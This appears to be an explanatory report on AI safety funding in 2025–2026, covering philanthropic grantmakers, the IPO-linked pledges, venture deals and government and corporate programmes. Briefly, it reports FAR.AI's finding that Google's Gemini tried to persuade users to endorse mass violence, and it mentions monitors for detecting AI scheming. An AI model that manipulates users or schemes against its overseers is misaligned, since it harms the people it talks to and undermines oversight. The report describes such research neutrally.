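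Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit that funds research on wild animals, thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The grant records offer only limited support for this in AI safety.

### The growth of 2025 and 2026

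Even the largest funder was slow to expand after 2022. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical research at Open Philanthropy (since renamed), acknowledged that a lack of grantmakers had held this work back for a year or two, partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He also said that when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

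More capable models had made safety experiments more practical, and in early 2025 the team concluded that money and talent now limited progress more than a shortage of good research directions did. It published Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited proposals on several topics, and made grants under the call simpler to approve. Its giving to technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

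Coefficient Giving reports that it committed a combined $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, which would be about six times the 2024 total. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend the year creating organisations that could use large sums later.

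The organisation gives two main reasons for the rush. Its leaders now think that AI that transforms the world could arrive within a few years, though they consider most of the work worthwhile even if it takes longer. They also expect other donors to put a lot of new money into the field. Groups need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years, and those that grow now will be able to use the new money well when it comes.

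The second reason involves a risk that the new donors won't arrive, leaving Coefficient Giving as the only funder that can afford to sustain the organisations it helped build. Epoch AI's latest grant renewal, for instance, is $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four.

The grant platform Manifund compiles the latest figures for thirteen funders in its *AI safety funder bulletin*. The table shows these figures as of 1 November 2026, with the basis for each forecast. The staff column counts full-time equivalents working on AI safety grants, including support staff.

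| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Staff | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 75 | The funder's own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 3 | Estimate, from $130m+ in grants close to completion in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 18 | Target on a web page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 11 | Stated maximum for all its focus areas |
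| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | 12 | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 10 | Main round's recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2 | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | 1 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | close to $0 | $11m | 1 | Projection from ten months |
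| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | 2 | One year's share of a €50m pledge |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | 2 | Projection from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | $1.2m | $4m | 1 | Estimate around the old fund's closure |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, more than three times as much. Part of the increase comes from funders that gave nothing in 2025 or published no figure for that year. Among the eight funders with a substantial sum recorded for 2025, the 2026 total is about two and a half times the 2025 total.

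Several of the larger funders are little known outside the field. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises rich donors on where to give, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. By August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million for the year. Macroscopic might spend up to $100 million on AI safety. That figure is an upper limit because its focus areas include animal welfare as well as AI misuse and cooperation between advanced AI systems.

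SFF gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. In its main round of 2026 it recommended $63 million, more than double the top of its forecast. Nearly all of the increase came from Moskovitz, who joined as a second donor and funded $29 million. Tallinn funded the other $34 million, about the same as SFF had recommended in all of 2025.

The LTFF's grantmaking, by contrast, shrank. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, in 100 to 200 grants, but only $1.2 million in 20 grants in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million of the LTFF's remaining money.

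Older American foundations have barely entered the field. The Packard Foundation's grant record *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, for example, lists two grants for meetings of scientists from different countries, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Coefficient Giving currently commits that much in a few hours.

### Why the totals disagree

Sources put 2024 giving by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, at either $46 million or $168 million, and both figures are correct. The lower figure covers only technical AI safety research. The higher one also includes security, which protects AI systems from theft and misuse, and field-building, which pays for courses, fellowships and other ways of bringing people in. These other areas therefore account for roughly $122 million. A count of Open Philanthropy's grant database also gave $46 million for all its AI safety work in 2023,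 and some people may have carried that number over to the wrong year.

The choice between the narrow and broad measures also affects the growth rate. Funding for technical safety grew 3.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, while the broader total slightly more than doubled. Comparing the narrow figure for 2024 with the broad one for 2025 would give growth of more than sevenfold, most of it due to the change in measure.

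The bulletin's compiler got the table's $409 million for 2025 by adding two of Coefficient Giving's public lists, $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks. The first list includes governance work that may not be counted in the organisation's own figure of $351 million, and the second may include projects that have little to do with AI.

Public lists also lag behind funding decisions. On 1 November 2026 the same two lists showed about $287 million for the year so far, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August alone. At least three large grants were missing, including $160 million for the new research organisation Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. Grants can also change category or date after publication, and the listed total for catastrophic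 risks in 2025 fell by $12 million in two weeks.

The gap between commitments and payments can be just as large. The OpenAI Foundation set a goal of at least $1 billion in a year across all its programmes, and it counts a grant towards that goal once the agreement is approved. In September 2026, Inside Philanthropy reported more than $750 million in approved agreements but just under $200 million in payments. SFF's published figures are recommendations, which donors can still refuse to pay. In October 2026, the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

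This may also explain a discrepancy in Coefficient Giving's figures for 2026. Berger expected the organisation to give away $2 billion, half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That leaves $1 billion for everything else, but the organisation planned to commit more than that to AI safety alone, plus at least $150 million to biosecurity. Berger may have been counting payments while his colleagues counted commitments.

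Double counting, by contrast, inflates the totals. The LTFF, for instance, got about 40 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. In 2026 it put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors award grants together. These sums are small beside $1 billion, so removing the overlap would hardly change the total. The overlap matters more for a small fund, because most of the money it appears to contribute can come from other donors.

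Manifund has tried to put all these records in one place. When its database Trace opened in August 2026, it covered $2.8 billion in AI safety funding from more than 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace*. By November it covered $3.5 billion. Some of the additional $700 million must be older grants that the compilers had only just found, so the increase doesn't measure three months' giving. The compilers also include rough guesses, labelled as such, where funders publish nothing. They have individual records for only 9 per cent of the money for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which tries to fill urgent gaps.

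### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving provided 72 per cent of the 2025 total in the table, or 69 per cent if its own figure of $351 million replaces the bulletin's. If the forecasts hold, its share will fall to 54 per cent in 2026, though the amount it gives will more than double. The top three funders gave 89 per cent in 2025 and expect to give 78 per cent in 2026.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding up the squares. One funder with all the money would score 1, two equal funders 0.5 and ten 0.1. AI safety funding scores 0.54 for 2025, equivalent to slightly fewer than two equal funders, and 0.33 for 2026, equivalent to three. Much of this improvement depends on the OpenAI Foundation and Longview reaching totals that neither has confirmed.

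Counting organisations also makes the field look more diverse than counting donors would. Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also paid for nearly half of SFF's main round and promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, to which Tallinn offered $10 million. A researcher could receive grants from three funders with different staff and procedures, even though all the money came from the same household.

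Coefficient Giving has tried to bring in more donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before, out of more than $1 billion for all causes. Having several donors makes a field safer if one of them loses interest, but it helps grantees only if the donors decide separately. If they all follow Coefficient Giving's advice, a project it dislikes will still struggle to get funding.

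The head of the company that runs SFF's funding rounds admitted in September that its procedure for the 2026 round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund never went through. With so few other large funders in the field, these problems may have decided whether a project went ahead at all.

### How funders decide

At a large funder, a grant normally starts with one staff member. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's governance team. When a proposal arrives, the grantmaker investigates it, suggests changes and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. The grantmaker might ask the applicant to expand one part of the budget and drop another, or make the second year's money depend on results from the first. Grantmakers also come up with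 projects themselves and look for people to run them.

Coefficient Giving has shortened its grantmaking process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for a new institute twelve days after his first conversation with the organisation.

Smaller funders divide grant decisions among many people. SFF had twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, and about forty other people, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000, can approve quick grants between rounds. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, the 22 people in its regranting programme have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant.

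In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund compares its approach with venture capital, where most bets can fail if a few succeed on a large enough scale. The fund also asks what an applicant would do with extra money, since an organisation with an excellent record may already have all it can use. This makes rejections hard to interpret, because a proposal can be rejected even when everyone who reads it thinks well of the applicant.

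### Large grants and small applicants

Most of the money is not open to general applications. Only six of the thirteen funders in the table accept them, and together those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, roughly 8 per cent of the total. Coefficient Giving has open calls on particular subjects, and its training and field-building team considers some requests outside those calls. Otherwise its staff generally find grantees through their own research.

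The grant platform grantmaking.ai, which is part of Manifund, ran a $1 million round for small projects in 2026. It received 581 applications and funded 33, or 5.7 per cent, with an average grant of about $30,000. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 endorsed projects received no funding. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, picked eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

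A low success rate can reflect weak applications rather than a shortage of money. Easy forms attract such applications, and grantmaking.ai's reviewers screened out 143. But funding the 58 endorsed projects at the average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million. Coefficient Giving could cover that with half a day's worth of its 2026 commitments, but it couldn't easily find the time to judge the projects. The two public lists show 232 grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million each. To spend $1 billion in grants of $30,000, Coefficient Giving's staff would have to approve about 33,000 a year.

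Small applicants can get some help from BlueDot Impact, which made more than a thousand small grants in 2026 and has taken over Coefficient Giving's programme for people changing careers. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that billionaires have covered most of the obvious needs, and that small donors matter most to political candidates and partisan organisations that can't accept certain institutional money. The claim about billionaires is plausible for established research groups, but the LTFF's managers, who had years of applications from individuals, had trouble with the kind of grant that large institutions find awkward.

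Hazell estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. The table's total of 140 is higher mainly because it includes support staff, and perhaps because funders have hired since. If Hazell's range is about right, each grantmaker will be responsible for $30 million to $60 million in 2026.

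At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw promising proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. The organisation also paused a call for governance projects, partly to free staff to create new grants. Hazell was moving to Astralis when he wrote this and wanted to persuade readers to become grantmakers, so he had reasons to stress the staff shortage. But in September Coefficient Giving also named staff time as the main limit on its work, even though it was approving grants much faster by then.

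Funders and AI companies often want the same people. Berger writes that some candidates for grantmaking jobs could earn millions of dollars a year on a company's safety team, which his organisation won't match. Funders also hire from one another. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by November Schmidt Sciences had listed no successor on its website. Two of its calls for proposals still had no results, though decisions were due that summer. The programme's team had about two people, so the departure may have contributed to the delay.

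Hazell argues that extra grantmakers would bring in more money, because donors are more willing to give when someone competent can find and check projects for them. That would make the shortage worse than it looks from the grant records, which leave out money that donors never offered. The lack of grantmakers could also explain Coefficient Giving's recent decision to make much larger grants, apart from the merits of the projects, since one grant of $70 million needs far less staff time than a thousand grants of $70,000.

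### Money from AI company shares

The next increase may come from the people whose companies build the most capable AI systems. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic together held about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they paid out 10 per cent a year, charities would receive about $37 billion annually. Most of that money would presumably go to other causes, but 5 per cent of it would match the total that the thirteen funders in the table expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

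Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares began trading on 19 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sorts the charitable promises by how firm they are.

The company itself has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. It hasn't said when the fund will distribute money. The first announced commitment was $200 million for research on how AI affects workers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Most grant totals define AI safety too narrowly to include this research.

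Anthropic employees have more direct influence. About half have joined a programme in which the company adds up to three shares for every share an employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated these pledges at $23 billion and the company's contribution at $53 billion, based on a share price of $95. Its interviews suggest much of the money will go to AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism.

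The seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money or when.

So far the listing has changed plans more than budgets. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. But many can't sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year from the listing for most of theirs. Once employees can give shares away, they can put them into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Anthropic has pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco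 Bay Area through 2027, and the first payments went to a food bank, a winter shelter and other local causes.

The donations that Coefficient Giving is preparing for may also be much smaller than people hope. Excluding the founders' pledges, the promised donations were worth $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion at the 23 November price of $87.64. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as the whole field expects to receive in 2026. The Next Web points out that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies just when the case for it might be growing stronger. The money would also come from the companies that the recipients examine, which raises a question about their independence.

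In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks how likely it is that the value or revenue of the leading AI companies will fall drastically within two years, for instance by 80 per cent. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher. Both are informal guesses. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. If they are, such a fall might leave existing and new funders with less to give at the same time.

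Some of them have at least partly protected themselves. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but this doesn't protect the nonprofit's budget from a fall in the shares. Coefficient Giving gives away any shares it gets from investing in AI safety companies, so that its policy grants stay independent of how those companies perform.

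An 80 per cent fall from the price of 23 November would reduce the $144 billion to about $29 billion. That is still more than fifteen times what the field expects to receive in 2026, but only part of it would go to AI safety, and over many years. AI safety might therefore have more money after a crash than it had in 2024. The crash would be hardest on organisations that had hired staff in the expectation of much more funding.

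Another person Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter much, because money would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That is reasonable if a crash means that dangerous systems are further away. But shares can also collapse because of high interest rates, a price war or a scandal at one company, while AI research continues. Safety work would then depend heavily on how long existing grants last. Redwood Research has two years of funding and Epoch AI has three, but someone living on a $30,000 grant would soon need a new donor.

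## Investment deals and published budgets: money from investors, companies and governments

Besides philanthropic grants, AI safety work can be funded by investors who buy a share in it, governments that commission it, or AI companies that pay for it. On a broad definition of AI safety, investors already provide about as much money as the main philanthropic funders. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026), an analysis by a seller of market reports, counts about $626 million of investment in AI safety companies in 2025, against roughly $566 million from those funders. But most of these companies sell tools to businesses. The investment total would be far smaller if it covered only alignment research, and many times larger if it included frontier labs founded with safety aims.

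### Tools for businesses that use AI

Between January 2024 and May 2026, New Market Pitch counted 54 publicly disclosed share sales of at least $300,000 by companies whose core activity is reducing harms and failures in AI systems. The sales raised about $1.43 billion, including $369 million in all of 2024 and $439 million from nine sales in the first five months of 2026.

| Company | Raised, January to May 2026 | Round | Main product |
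|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | $150m | Series A | Evaluation |
| Goodfire | $150m | Series B | Understanding and controlling models |
| WitnessAI | $58m | Growth equity | Monitoring |
| JetStream Security | $34m | First financing | Risk management |
| Fiddler AI | $30m | Series C | Monitoring |
| AIM Intelligence | $7m | Follow-on | Red teaming |
| OpenBox AI | $5m | First financing | Risk management |
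| Galtea | $3.2m | Follow-on | Evaluation |
| Skipr | $2m | First financing | Risk management |

Monitoring software checks what a model or an AI agent does while it works and enforces the customer's rules. Risk-management products track the AI systems a business uses and produce records for its auditors. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Sellers can withhold all three from anyone who doesn't pay, so economic theory predicts that investors will put their money into them.

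It is debatable how much of the $439 million went toward safety. LMArena is best known for its public ranking of models, which it compiles by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. The ranking helps buyers choose a model, but people can prefer an answer that is wrong or harmful. Without LMArena, the total falls to $289 million.

The growth also depends on a few large deals. New Market Pitch counted $96 million of investment in the first five months of 2025, so investment seems to have more than quadrupled in a year. Without LMArena's and Goodfire's deals, the 2026 figure would have been about $139 million, less than 50 per cent more than in 2025. North American companies received 97 per cent of the 2026 money, and two-thirds of the deals went to companies that had raised money before, up from about a third in 2025.

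Investors have also lost interest in companies that sell little besides guardrails, which are filters that block forbidden requests or answers. These companies raised $51 million in 2024, $21 million in 2025 and nothing in early 2026. New Market Pitch thinks customers still want guardrails but now get them as part of a larger monitoring or risk-management product. If so, a start-up with a useful safety technique may fail to raise money because the technique is too small to support a business on its own.

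### Frontier labs with safety aims

Among companies founded to make AI safe, those that build AI themselves have received the largest investments. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised $1 billion from the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, according to Adekoya (2025), a literature review written for a research fellowship. The 2024 round was nearly three times New Market Pitch's total for that year, which evidently excludes frontier labs. The company's stated mission was "to safely develop superintelligence". It had no product at the time, so its investors were buying a stake in whatever its researchers might build.

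OpenAI and Anthropic also began with a strong emphasis on safety, and philanthropists funded both early on. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz donated $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 through their foundation. Neither they nor the foundation owns any part of OpenAI. In 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million round, which Tuna says was "before it was obvious that these labs would make money". By November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million.

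Later investors had much stronger commercial reasons. Anthropic completed a funding round in February 2026 that valued it at $380 billion, nine months before it went public at about four times that valuation. Investors who paid those prices may have cared about safety, but above all they had to believe that Anthropic would sell a great deal of AI.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that less than two weeks after the February round, current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of their own shares. The money from such a sale goes to the employees, so it can make future donors rich but adds nothing to Anthropic's research budget.

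Most of the money a lab actually receives goes to computing power, staff and sales. If a lab raised $10 billion and spent 5 per cent of it on safety research, that would be $500 million, almost as much as the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025. At 0.5 per cent, it would be $50 million. Nobody outside the lab can tell which is closer to the truth, so anyone adding the frontier labs to a total for safety investment has to guess how much to count. They should include some of the $10 billion but not all of it, because most of it pays for capabilities.

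### Alignment research as a business

Goodfire is the clearest recent case of investors paying for something close to alignment research. It works on interpretability, and wants to use an understanding of what happens inside a model to build tools for monitoring and editing its behaviour. New Market Pitch places it in a category that received no money in 2024 and about $100 million in 2025. In early 2026, Goodfire's $150 million was the category's only funding.

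In the same year, Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, where Geoffrey Irving will lead rigorous alignment research. The investment in Goodfire was nearly the same size, but its investors will make money only if its discoveries lead to something customers buy, while Resolution can spend years on a theorem that no customer would pay for. Goodfire is still evidence against the strongest version of the economic argument, since investors have backed a company whose product depends on fairly basic research. One company is not enough to show that investors would fund most kinds of alignment work.

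AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued in 2024 that the field needed many more start-ups, partly for financial reasons. It said that some people who would never donate to a nonprofit will invest in a company, and that if the company succeeds, its founders and employees can fund others. Investors also expect most of their companies to fail, so they might pay for an expensive experiment that a cautious organisation would turn down.

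AE Studio also argued that progress on alignment as a whole is hard to measure, but a company that takes on one small part of the problem soon learns whether customers find its solution useful. It thought businesses serving other safety organisations should rely on payments from those organisations, because a supplier with a grant can carry on even if there is little demand for its help.

A common objection is that such companies would speed up capabilities research. AE Studio replied that so many more people already work on capabilities that a few start-ups would make hardly any difference. One proponent of this argument guessed that voluntary restraint slowed capabilities by at most 5 per cent and probably halved the rate of progress on safety. These estimates were not based on data, and they depend on the assumption that the people who hold back are unusually good at safety research.

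The more difficult objection is that entrepreneurs will focus on whatever their investors pay attention to. AE Studio accepted this, and also accepted that a company with customers may develop methods that work on current models but fail on more capable ones. It hoped to find investors with longer time horizons, and suggested that a method's failure on stronger models could be useful evidence. The failure is useful only if somebody tests the method on those models before people rely on it.

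Other critics pointed out that directors have duties to their investors, and said they had seen several companies fail because the founders' personal goals didn't fit those duties. One remedy is to register as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' returns. This protects directors who choose the purpose over some profit, but the company still needs another way to pay salaries if investors then refuse to put in more money.

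Investors also need a way to cash out, and for an alignment start-up the most likely one may be a sale to a large AI company that urgently wants its staff and methods. A start-up that has published everything has less to sell, so its founders would have a financial reason to keep their best findings secret. A company that publishes its work can still earn money if it has something else to sell, as some software companies do by giving away their programs and selling services around them.

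Founders and investors also face different risks. An investor with 30 companies can do well even if 29 fail, but each founder has only one. A founder who adopts the investor's attitude to risk may abandon a modest but useful project for one that will probably fail. AE Studio suggested that safety start-ups could put a small part of their shares into a common pool, so that they would all gain if one became very valuable. No study appears to have compared the research of investor-backed alignment groups with that of similar grant-funded groups, so how often investors distort the work is unknown.

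### Reasons for saying no

Venture capital firms seldom explain their rejections in public, and none appears to have published its reasons for declining an AI safety start-up. Adekoya found that few of them have explicit safety policies. He reviewed four well-known American firms and inferred some of their positions from blog posts and press releases, so his review is better evidence of what the firms say than of how they choose investments.

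One of the four is Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has called AI safety regulation a "negative, risk-aversion frame". The firm helped set up a political committee that opposes restrictive AI laws. Yet it invested in Safe Superintelligence, and New Market Pitch lists it among the investors in the safety companies of early 2026.

The cryptographer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, in large part because he did not want to signal approval. An investor who did put money in had the same worry and discussed it at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and a colleague. Dai's reason is separate from weak demand and from the problem that rivals can copy findings. Some investors who care a great deal about safety may avoid the frontier labs because they think the labs make the danger worse.

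### Investors who specialise in safety

A small group of investors tries to earn a return while reducing the risks from AI. One of them, Halcyon Futures, also makes grants. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, it offers up to $500,000 to a person changing careers and up to $3 million to a new nonprofit, and it invests up to $5 million in a company, occasionally much more. Halcyon says it has helped launch 30 organisations, which have since raised $500 million from others, but it does not say how much they would have raised without its help.

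Macroscopic also makes both grants and investments. The Safe AI Fund, founded by a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, invests in companies at a very early stage. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to very powerful AI, says its research helped create another safety-focused venture fund.

Other organisations look for founders before there is a company to invest in. In October 2026 BlueDot Impact and Entrepreneurs First, a firm that invests in individuals and helps them start companies, announced a programme called Fulcrum. It opens with a seven-day online challenge, and those who finish can be considered for BlueDot's grants or for a fellowship and investment from Entrepreneurs First. Neither organisation has published amounts. At their earlier *AI Security Hackathon*, a 12-hour event in London for 30 people, they asked for ideas that contributed to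 AI security or safety and were also "venture scalable", meaning able to grow large enough to interest venture capitalists. A method that only five AI companies would ever use could easily contribute to security or safety without being venture scalable.

Promotional claims are common in this part of the field. BlueDot Impact's *Inside Seldon Lab*, an invitation to a talk about an organisation that funds founders, predicts that security for human-level AI "will become the second largest industry in history". People recruiting founders have a strong incentive to believe this, and the 2026 deals are nowhere near that scale.

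Coefficient Giving may soon be a bigger investor than any of these specialists. It says that some of the most important safety work happens in for-profit companies. In October 2026 it announced that, to keep its policy work independent, it would by default pass the shares it receives directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The charity says the shares' value is uncertain and expects no cash from them for some time (*Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, Against Malaria Foundation, 2026).

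These investments are expected to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, according to the bulletin. Part of that will go to biosecurity, but even half of $400 million would be a large addition to the sums that New Market Pitch counted. Coefficient Giving will negotiate for shares like an investor but spend any profit on mosquito nets, so it can back a company with valuable research but poor commercial prospects. Growth in total investment in safety companies could therefore partly reflect philanthropy.

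Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders. Its Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026, offers funding ranging from $200,000 for an idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. Coefficient Giving especially hopes to attract staff from the frontier labs, because it thinks many of them could achieve more with their own projects.

### Governments

The United Kingdom made the first large public commitment when it gave £100 million in 2023 to a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The institute does its own work and pays outside researchers through a programme called the Alignment Project. Matt Clifford, who says on his website that he led the design of the taskforce, co-founded and chairs Entrepreneurs First.

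In February 2026 the UK government announced that its AI alignment project had £27 million for about 60 pieces of research, an average of £450,000 each. The project had started with about £15 million. Researchers get grants, computing power and advice from the institute's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

The £27 million comes from British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and from several philanthropic funders, so not all of it is British public spending. Nobody has published how much each one gave. Some of the money may already be counted in the philanthropy totals, since Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund are among the backers.

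The list also includes Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund and another investment firm, Sympatico Ventures. In economic theory, investors have little reason to pay for research that anyone can use, but these three may have given because they care about safety. A fund that invests in safety companies also benefits from a larger supply of ideas and people.

In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, on keeping control of AI systems, and on making them robust. For its second cycle, American universities had until 6 November 2026 to submit short proposals for one-year awards of about $1.5 million. Each award is about two and a half times the average Alignment Project grant and could pay for a small group. The programme matters to professors who used to find federal agencies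 uninterested in alignment, although a one-year award covers only part of a doctorate.

Governments also need safety research for their regulators. The European Union's AI Office was due to gain binding powers over the most capable models on 2 August 2026, while the British and American institutes test models with the companies' consent. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by the philanthropic fund Founders Pledge, describes all these bodies as small teams that rely on outside experts for their basic work.

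The fund gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, both research nonprofits, partly to develop tests of how well AI systems manipulate people. The AI Office needs such tests to enforce its rules. The $700,000 would count as philanthropy, though a public authority will use the results. Government spending can therefore be low even when the government wants the work, because donors are paying for it.

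Public money can also disappear after an election or a change of priorities. Founders Pledge thinks political support for the British institute has weakened under the present government, and has paid a think tank $100,000 for opinion polls and press work to defend the institute. Founders Pledge was explaining its own grants, so it had reason to emphasise the danger. The growth of the Alignment Project is evidence against weakening support, but part of that growth came from outside backers.

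### AI companies

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund to support outside safety research. They set it up through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with help from Jaan Tallinn and several foundations. The fund has had a total of just over $10 million. Even if the four companies had supplied all of it, each would have paid less than $1 million a year on average.

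The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared over $5 million. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors that detect scheming from a system's outward behaviour, and several others are testing whether AI could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The forum has announced no more grants since then, and it intends to spend the fund's remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

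This kind of arrangement could keep five companies from each waiting for the others to pay. By creating it, the labs showed that they can cooperate. But they contributed very little, and they have let it run down while their own revenues and the philanthropic budgets were growing fast.

Companies that supply the AI industry have made pledges too. In October 2026 Nvidia promised computing power "valued at $250 million" to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread over five years, that is $50 million a year, far more than the Frontier Model Forum's fund ever had. Nvidia makes the chips, so its own cost may be well below the stated value. Somebody else will still need to pay the researchers' salaries. Mercor, which hires experts to help train AI models, has promised $5 million for safety research, partly in the form of its experts' time.

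The Next Web lists two other large corporate gifts that are not budgets for safety research: $200 million that Anthropic has committed with the Gates Foundation, and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits.

The biggest unknown is how much the labs spend on their own safety research. None of them appears to publish a yearly figure, and one would be hard to calculate because safety and commercial work overlap. Making a model follow instructions better can help both safety and sales, and the same chips can run safety experiments and train new products. OpenAI was unusually specific in 2023, when it promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent systems. By later accounts, the team never received what it was promised, and OpenAI disbanded it in 2024.

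Researchers outside a company can sometimes prompt it to spend more on safety. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini model would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused to endorse such violence itself when asked directly. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance rate on these topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge. Nobody has disclosed how much this work cost. Google's response is what one would expect if reputation drives company spending, since the flaw was embarrassing and clearly Google's.

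### Compared with spending on AI

People often compare funding for AI safety with spending on AI itself. Tuna speaks of "hundreds of billions of dollars going into making AI more capable". Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. Capital spending covers lasting assets such as buildings and equipment, and much of it now goes to data centres for AI.

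The main philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. The four companies would spend roughly $390 on capital projects for every dollar these funders give, down from about $720 in 2025. The ratio would fall because philanthropy is growing faster, although the gap in dollars would widen by more than $300 billion.

The ratio is only a rough guide, because it compares different kinds of spending. Grants mostly pay for a few years of people's work, while capital spending buys data centres that serve customers for years, and some of it has nothing to do with advanced AI. The smaller figure also excludes the companies' own safety research, although the larger one includes the chips that research runs on. If 1 per cent of the $725 billion bought computing power for safety experiments, that would be $7.25 billion, about four times the philanthropic total.

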